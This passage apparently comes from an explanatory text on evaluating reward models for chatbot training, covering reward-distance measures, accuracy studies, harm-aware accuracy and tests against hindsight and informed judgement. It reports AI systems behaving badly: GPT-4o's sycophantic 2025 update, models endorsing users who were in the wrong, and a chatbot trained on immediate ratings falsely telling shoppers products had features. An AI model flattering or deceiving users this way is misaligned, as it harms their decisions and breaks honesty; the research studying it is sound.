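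If researchers know the true rewards, they can compare them with the learned ones directly instead of counting correctly ranked pairs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which can be calculated without training a policy. EPIC first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. For example, a navigation system might get a point for each mile towards its destination and lose one for each mile away from it. These points add up to the same total on every route to the destination, so they don't change which route is best. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

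In the example with three answers, suppose each reward model gives the true values but with two of them swapped. The bottom-swap model's scores have a correlation of 0.68 with the true values and an EPIC distance of 0.40, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 for the top-swap model. The better model therefore has the lower EPIC distance, even though both models have the same accuracy.

It does so only because the gap between 10 and 4 is larger than the gap between 4 and 0. If the middle answer were worth 6, the two distances would be swapped, even though the bottom-swap model would still be the only one that leads to the best answer. The distance measures how large the errors are, but not whether they change which answer ranks first.

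A small enough EPIC distance is guaranteed to limit the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned rewards, whereas accuracy offers no such guarantee. In the 2020 experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would do, even in new environments. *STARC* (2023) objects that EPIC provides no bound on worst-case regret when regret is defined more broadly, and proposes a family of distances that does. These distances take into account what actions lead to in a particular environment, which EPIC deliberately ignores, and they tracked worst-case regret more closely in the paper's experiments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC because computing it involves situations outside the learned model's training data, where the model's rewards may be inaccurate.

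These distances are useful in simulations and in theory. Skalse and Abate, for instance, used one from the STARC family to show that mild misspecification can cause large errors. But a chatbot's developer can't calculate them because she has only people's comparisons, not the true values. She has to use accuracy or a similar measure, so she needs to know how well it predicts the results of training.

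### Ten reward models, each in turn the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels deliberately reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy, then optimised a chatbot against the proxy and measured how much of the possible improvement in gold score it achieved.

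The researchers describe the relationship as weak, but the rank correlation between accuracy and the chatbot's results was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The more important finding is probably that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The design may also have made accuracy look like a better predictor than it would be in practice, because the ten models differed mainly in how much random error their labels contained, whereas reward models from different developers are likely to have different kinds of faults.

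If random noise were a reward model's only fault, accuracy would say exactly how much of the apparent gain is real. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically for normally distributed values and noise, and it simplifies to

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain would be real, and at 90%, about 90% of it would be. Accuracy here means agreement with the true ranking, which is higher than agreement with noisy human labels. Some of their proxies did not follow this curve. With one gold standard, quality hardly fell as optimisation increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those tested against the first.

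Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. The advantage was smaller when they fixed the number of comparisons people would have to make, and for reinforcement learning it nearly disappeared. Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

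The choice of test questions and answers mattered more. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy on coding questions had a correlation of 0.72 with coding results but only 0.24 with mathematics results. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs compared a very good answer with an average one. This fits the example with three answers, where a mistake at the top of the ranking caused all the harm.

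### Accurate models that teach slowly

Some studies found that training with a more accurate reward model can give worse results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of their own training. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. On all three criteria, the best answers came from language models trained with moderately accurate reward models.

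This is weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm. The judges were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models they were assessing, so some of the paradox may come from the judges' mistakes. The researchers also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training time, so chance had a large effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models led to overfitting, but they tested only one reward-model design and one dataset.

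*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly how an accurate reward model can be bad for training. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the chatbot is likely to write, training barely changes the chatbot, even if the model ranks those answers correctly.

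Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't solve the problem of low variance, because developers usually put scores on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if the large differences between its scores involve only answers the chatbot rarely writes. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified chatbot, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if that model scores one good answer much higher than all others.

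In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used another reward model as the gold standard. They varied the proxies by training them on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by taking the gold scores and squeezing them together without changing their order. The table shows some of the reward models they used:

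| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

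Training on the squeezed model improved the answers much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one proxy improved them more than training on the gold scores. After one pass, the improvement in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the answers in the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

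The negative correlations are partly due to the experiment's design. Apart from the gold scores, there were only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ for other sets of models. They also found that the advantage of the inaccurate proxies didn't last, because with longer training the gold score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the gold scores didn't rise accordingly.

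In that experiment, different language models also did best with different reward models. This is a problem for any leaderboard that ranks reward models in a single order. A reward model may give one chatbot's typical answers clearly different scores but give another's nearly the same score.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Razin and some of the same colleagues went on to ask which particular mistakes slow training down. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified chatbot that answers a single prompt. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no side effects on the others, each answer gets a push at every moment equal to

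push = probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

A positive push tends to make the answer more likely. The size of the push depends on the answer's current probability, so a common answer of middling quality can get a stronger push than a rare excellent one.

Return to the answers worth 10, 4 and 0, and suppose the chatbot starts out giving them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The table shows the first push on each answer under four sets of scores:

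| Scores for the answers worth 10, 4 and 0 | Push on the 10 | Push on the 4 | Push on the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 (correct) | +0.09 | +0.81 | −0.90 |
| 10, 0, 0 (middle answer underrated) | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| 10, 0, 4 (bottom-swap) | +0.07 | −0.86 | +0.79 |
| 4, 10, 0 (top-swap) | +0.01 | +2.09 | −2.10 |

With the correct scores, the middle answer gets about nine times as strong a push as the best one. The chatbot soon gives the middle answer almost every time, and the average score rises to nearly 4. The middle answer is then barely above average, so it gets hardly any push, and the best answer gets hardly any because it is still so rare. Training stalls, so the chatbot takes a long time to find the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

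Underrating the middle answer is a **beneficial** error. Training then reinforces only the best answer, and in this example the chatbot settles on it several times sooner than with the correct scores.

Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of benign error. One is a wrong score that is still below the chatbot's initial average score, since the answer will usually become less likely anyway. The other is a wrong score for an answer that the chatbot almost never writes. Rare, overrated answers can still be dangerous because the proof covers only a limited period of training. As training gets longer, the answer has to be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to hold. Best-of-n sampling with a large n can also find a rare, overrated answer without any training.

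The familiar kind of **harmful** error is giving a bad answer the highest score, so that the chatbot learns to give it. A middling score can also be harmful if it goes to a bad answer that the chatbot already gives often. Because the bottom-swap model makes this second error, the chatbot gets stuck on the answer worth 0 before it eventually reaches the answer worth 10. A developer who stopped training at that stage would have done better with the top-swap model, which moves the chatbot quickly to the answer worth 4. So knowing which answer each reward model ranks first isn't enough to tell which model is better for training.

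Training on one answer normally affects similar answers too, so learning the middle answer may help the chatbot reach the best one if the two are similar. If they are very different, the chatbot may never reach the best answer. The same problem can arise when a computer program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following either could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both.

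### A more forgiving accuracy score

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design harm-aware accuracy. It works like ordinary accuracy, except that a wrong ranking doesn't count as a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the chatbot's average. Suppose the average is 5, and a reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will tend to move the chatbot away from the rejected answer anyway. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model, and calculating it requires a sample of the chatbot's answers.

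Researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the improvement in gold score with each measure of accuracy. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the improvement better and would have led a developer to choose a better reward model. A further version that gave more weight to pairs of answers the chatbot was likely to write didn't consistently help. All the correlations between accuracy and improvement were below 0.4, and some were negative.

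This is much lower than Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that Shang and colleagues used existing reward models with different designs and training data, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. They suggest that their own measure didn't do better because rankings give little information about how much better one answer is than another, and because test sets often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training. For instance, accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

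Results for personalised reward models are similar. Ma and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with results from reinforcement learning. The two benchmarks they compared it with had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

### Checking accuracy against real votes

Most of these experiments used a reward model as the judge, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models choose between answers written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of that language model on each reward model's choices. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies and a few models without this training.

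The best copy scored 1,216 and the original 1,178, so users would prefer the best copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Training with those four reward models seems to have made no difference that users noticed.

Accuracy at predicting human votes was the best single predictor of these results. The most accurate reward model, which matched only 66.6% of votes, also produced the best copy. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known chatbots by popularity had almost no relationship with how well it trained a new chatbot, presumably because errors about individual answers cancel out in such a ranking. Scores on RewardBench, then the main public benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the results.

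Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training. This is plausible, but with nine reward models and many possible measures, the best correlation is probably partly luck.

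Their result is more favourable to accuracy than Shang and colleagues', and their method may explain some of the difference. They measured accuracy on votes from the same website that later judged the chatbots, so the accuracy test closely matched the final evaluation. They also trained each copy once, on a fixed set of answers that the original model had written. This kind of training gives a language model fewer opportunities than reinforcement learning does to find answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model never scores the new answers that the language model learns to write.

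### What accuracy is still good for

A developer can still use accuracy to reject poor reward models. Razin and colleagues found that training against an inaccurate one may quickly raise its scores without improving the answers. They also found that training with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less change to the language model, which leaves less room for over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because it picks the best answer every time, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

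Accuracy is a poor way to choose between reward models that are all fairly good. A difference of two or three percentage points on a public benchmark is probably a weak guide to which model would produce the better chatbot. Accuracy is more informative when developers test on the prompts they will train on, include very good answers as well as average ones, and report results separately for each type of question. Reward variance is also worth checking, and measuring it requires no human labels.

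Best-of-n sampling can also test for over-optimisation, and it takes fairly little compute. Frick and colleagues had language models write 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, then recorded how often each reward model's highest-scoring answer was correct as it chose from between 1 and 32 of them. On a set of programming problems, many reward models started to choose worse answers as the number of answers grew. This measure didn't predict the votes as well as accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues think it may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. For questions without checkable solutions, a developer could ask people to compare the highest-scoring of 32 answers with one picked at random. If people don't prefer the highest-scoring answer, further training on those scores is unlikely to help.

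## Tests against informed and later judgement

Asking people whether they prefer a chatbot's highest-scoring answers is a useful check only if they can recognise the better answer. They may not recognise it when a worse answer flatters them. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would then favour flattery. Harm-aware accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it also treats people's stated preferences as correct. Some researchers have therefore designed tests that judge models against something other than a person's next choice or first reaction.

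### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout.

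OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the user ratings score it 3 points below. The honest answer then leads by 0.5 points overall if the ratings have 30% of the weight, but trails by 0.5 if they have 50%. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

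Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests mostly showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI chose to base the launch decision on users' immediate approval. Its written guidelines for its models, which discourage sycophancy, would have supported a different decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

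### What flattery does to people who like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers report that, across these posts and a set of general requests for advice, models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero.

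The flattery can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Of the participants who had received disapproving answers, 75% apologised or admitted fault when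 writing to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering answers.

The experiments don't show how much of the effect was due to flattery. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Disapproval may have made some participants doubt themselves more than they should have. In the study of real conflicts, nobody established who was in the right, so some of the people who became more confident may have had good reason to be.

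The researchers chose the verdict of Reddit users as the standard for the imagined conflicts, and found similar results using the judgements of paid online workers. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were measuring how common sycophancy is, not defining how a model ought to behave. In a later letter to the journal Science about the study, quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role, since people expect different amounts of agreement and criticism from an adviser and an editor, for example. They add that any single human standard is imperfect.

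### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Asking for ratings later can reduce the influence of first impressions. A developer could wait until people have acted on a chatbot's advice, but this would be slow, and bad advice would harm them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but she has to ask about them. After they talk, she either buys one or doesn't. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television she bought has 8K resolution. She rates the chatbot only after learning the outcome. During training, Liang and colleagues also used a language model to play the shopper and the judge. They trained some chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations that the judge made after seeing the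 outcomes, and others on comparisons it made before seeing any outcome.

The shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature she needed. If the product had the feature, her score was the price of the cheapest product that had it divided by the price she paid. For example, she scored 0.75 if she paid $800 for a television when a $600 one would have met her needs.

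As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose but shoppers' scores fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none had it.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, giving each person a requirement such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

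| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

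### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even if the simulation contains errors. A chatbot's false claim about a television can improve an immediate rating by raising the shopper's expectations. But if developers hide the conversation from the simulator, the claim can't affect how the television turns out in the simulation. The simulator may still make errors about televisions, but the chatbot can't benefit by adding to them.

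This is a good argument against one kind of error, but a chatbot trained with wrong simulations can still learn to give bad advice. Suppose the simulation shows a brand's televisions lasting ten years when they actually fail after two. Raters would approve of advice to buy that brand, and the chatbot would learn to give it. The experiments provide little evidence about how serious this problem is, because they mainly simulated whether a product had a particular feature. Simulating the results of a career change would be much harder. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time.

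The human study also used a simple standard of value. The researchers told participants what they needed and decided how to score their purchases, so a shopper who got her 8K television would count as a success even if she never noticed the difference. In Lewis's terms, the test detects that the hotel room faces the car park, but not that the guest hardly looks at the sea. A simulation could include the shopper's later enjoyment, but someone would first have to predict what she enjoys, and that prediction would also need testing.

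Waiting for real consequences would avoid the errors of simulation but not errors of memory. Participants in the cold-water study made such an error when they chose the trial with more pain.

### Separating a value from a surface feature

In the shopping study, everyone knew what the shopper needed. A preference model usually has to infer what a person needs from past choices, where several things the person might care about can occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned only that the patient picks family doctors would recommend more of them, including some who don't explain treatments.

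Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences. In one item, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants for legal work. One tries to avoid causing harm and sends frequent updates, while the other focuses on correcting past errors and sends updates only when necessary. She always picks the first. The test question then swaps how often the two assistants send updates, and a language model has to predict which one she will choose.

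Her earlier choices can't settle the question. Suppose an assistant's value to her is the sum of a weight for avoiding harm, if it does that, and a weight for frequent updates, if it sends them. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these probabilities that she picks the harm-avoiding assistant:

| Weight on avoiding harm | Weight on frequent updates | Probability in the examples | Probability in the test |
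|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

In the examples, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, so all three models would have the same accuracy and log loss on any number of held-out choices of the same kind. The test question depends on the difference between the weights. Like Steinhardt's proposal to test models in changed circumstances, it uses a situation where the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

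Ashkinaze and colleagues gave questions like this to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, using 400 combinations of values, surface features and settings. On average, only 30% of the models' predictions had the user following the value, with rates from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving the models forty examples worked no better than giving them a handful, as expected if the examples can't separate the two readings. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. These models are old, so current ones may behave differently.

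A rate below 50% shows that the models tended to follow the surface feature, but not that they were wrong about the user. She is fictional, and her record doesn't include which feature mattered to her. Frequent updates may also matter a great deal to someone with a court case. The researchers accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the rates.

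The researchers ran three checks with people. In one, 28 people rated whether each contrast reflected deep values or shallow preferences. Their ratings matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time, leaving out undecided answers and counting only the values and those surface features that were in the final benchmark. In another, participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted her choice between two assistants. They picked the assistant with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the last, participants saw the value and surface feature behind each option and correctly matched them to the options' descriptions in 98% of 210 trials.

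These checks support the wording of the questions, but they didn't include the task that the models found hard. Participants didn't have to infer a value from a series of choices, or predict what would happen when a user's preferred value conflicted with a surface feature she also seemed to like. On that task, people might follow the updates too. Language models scored 95% and 99% on the two checks about the assistants, about as well as people did, so their difficulty seems to be in inferring the value rather than recognising it.

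The researchers also chose the values used as the standard, taking them from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Following Harry Frankfurt, they defined a deep value as something a person wants to want. They used a language model to generate surface features and people's ratings to choose among them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model picks up the deep values or the surface features. It could be useful for comparing models, but a high score wouldn't show that a model can identify what any real user values. To show that, one would have to offer a real user the two assistants with the updates swapped.

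### Paying people to find out what they want

A survey respondent might not know which of two assistants she would prefer after a month of using each. She could test them first, but if that takes a week and the survey pays a few dollars, she will probably guess. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) ask whether better incentives could persuade people to learn about an unfamiliar product before they say what it is worth to them.

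Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much a person values a product. She states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she buys the product at that price. She has no reason to understate or exaggerate, because her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays. However, the method gives her little reason to check whether her current opinion of the product is right.

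Honest but uninformed answers can be worse than none. Suppose a new app has a fault that makes it worthless to half of its users, while the other half don't mind the fault and value the app at $1. The average value is 50 cents. A free demo has a 50% chance of exposing the fault to all the users it would bother. A user who notices nothing wrong can't tell whether the fault doesn't bother her or the demo hid it, so she puts the chance that the app suits her at two thirds and reports a value of 67 cents. The average report is therefore 67 cents if the demo hides the fault and 33 cents if it exposes it, because half the users then report $0. Anyone who knew these odds could have guessed the correct average of 50 cents without asking any users. Nobody will test the app properly if doing so takes more than $1 worth of time.

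Camara and colleagues also ask each person to predict the average value that the others will state, before she states her own, and they pay a large bonus for accurate predictions. Suppose the average value of a piece of software is equally likely to be $10 or $20, and each person's own value is $10 above or below the average. If a woman tests the software and finds that it is worth $30 to her, the average must be $20. If it is worth nothing to her, the average must be $10. She could also work out the average from either of the other possible values, $10 and $20. So if she expects the others to test the software, and the bonus is worth more than her time, she will test it too in order to predict their average.

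If she expects nobody else to test it, she can predict that everyone will report $15, and she has no reason to test it either. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only her own behaviour. The uninformed equilibrium can disappear when people start with a little knowledge. If each person already knew whether the software was worth at least $10 to her, the average report would depend on how good the software was, so people would have a reason to learn more to predict that average.

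If people's values are unrelated, the bet gives them no reason to learn. But their errors tend to cancel out, so the average report is still close to the true average. The researchers prove that with enough participants and large enough bonuses, there is always an equilibrium in which the estimated average is as good as if all participants had known their own values and reported them truthfully. In every other equilibrium, it is at least as good as the best estimate possible without asking anyone. They prove a similar result for votes between two options.

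Their negative theorem covers quantities that depend on how values are spread, such as the number of buyers at a given price. For these, no mechanism can guarantee that every equilibrium gives results at least as good as the best estimate made without asking anyone. Suppose one product is worth $10 to everyone, while another is worth $20 to half of the population and nothing to the rest. People who haven't tried either product would report the average, $10, for both. But at a price of $15, nobody would go on buying the first product, while half of the population would go on buying the second. If people's values are independent, learning your own value wouldn't help you predict other people's answers, so the bet doesn't solve the problem.

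This is a serious limit for preference models, because developers often need to know how people differ. An average of $10 would hide a group who need the product badly, much as the pooled reward model hid the students who needed the Pell Grant. The standard of value here is each person's own judgement after learning about the product, as in a modest version of the informed-desire theories, but the designer decides to average the answers. Because the answers are in money, a rich person's mild interest can also count for more than a poor person's urgent need.

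Camara and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real people, and their theorems allow unlimited bonuses and any number of participants. They also assume that everyone can learn their own value at some finite cost. That assumption is reasonable for software, which people can try for a week and then stop using. If Paul is right about parenthood, it fails for someone deciding whether to have a child, however large the bonus.
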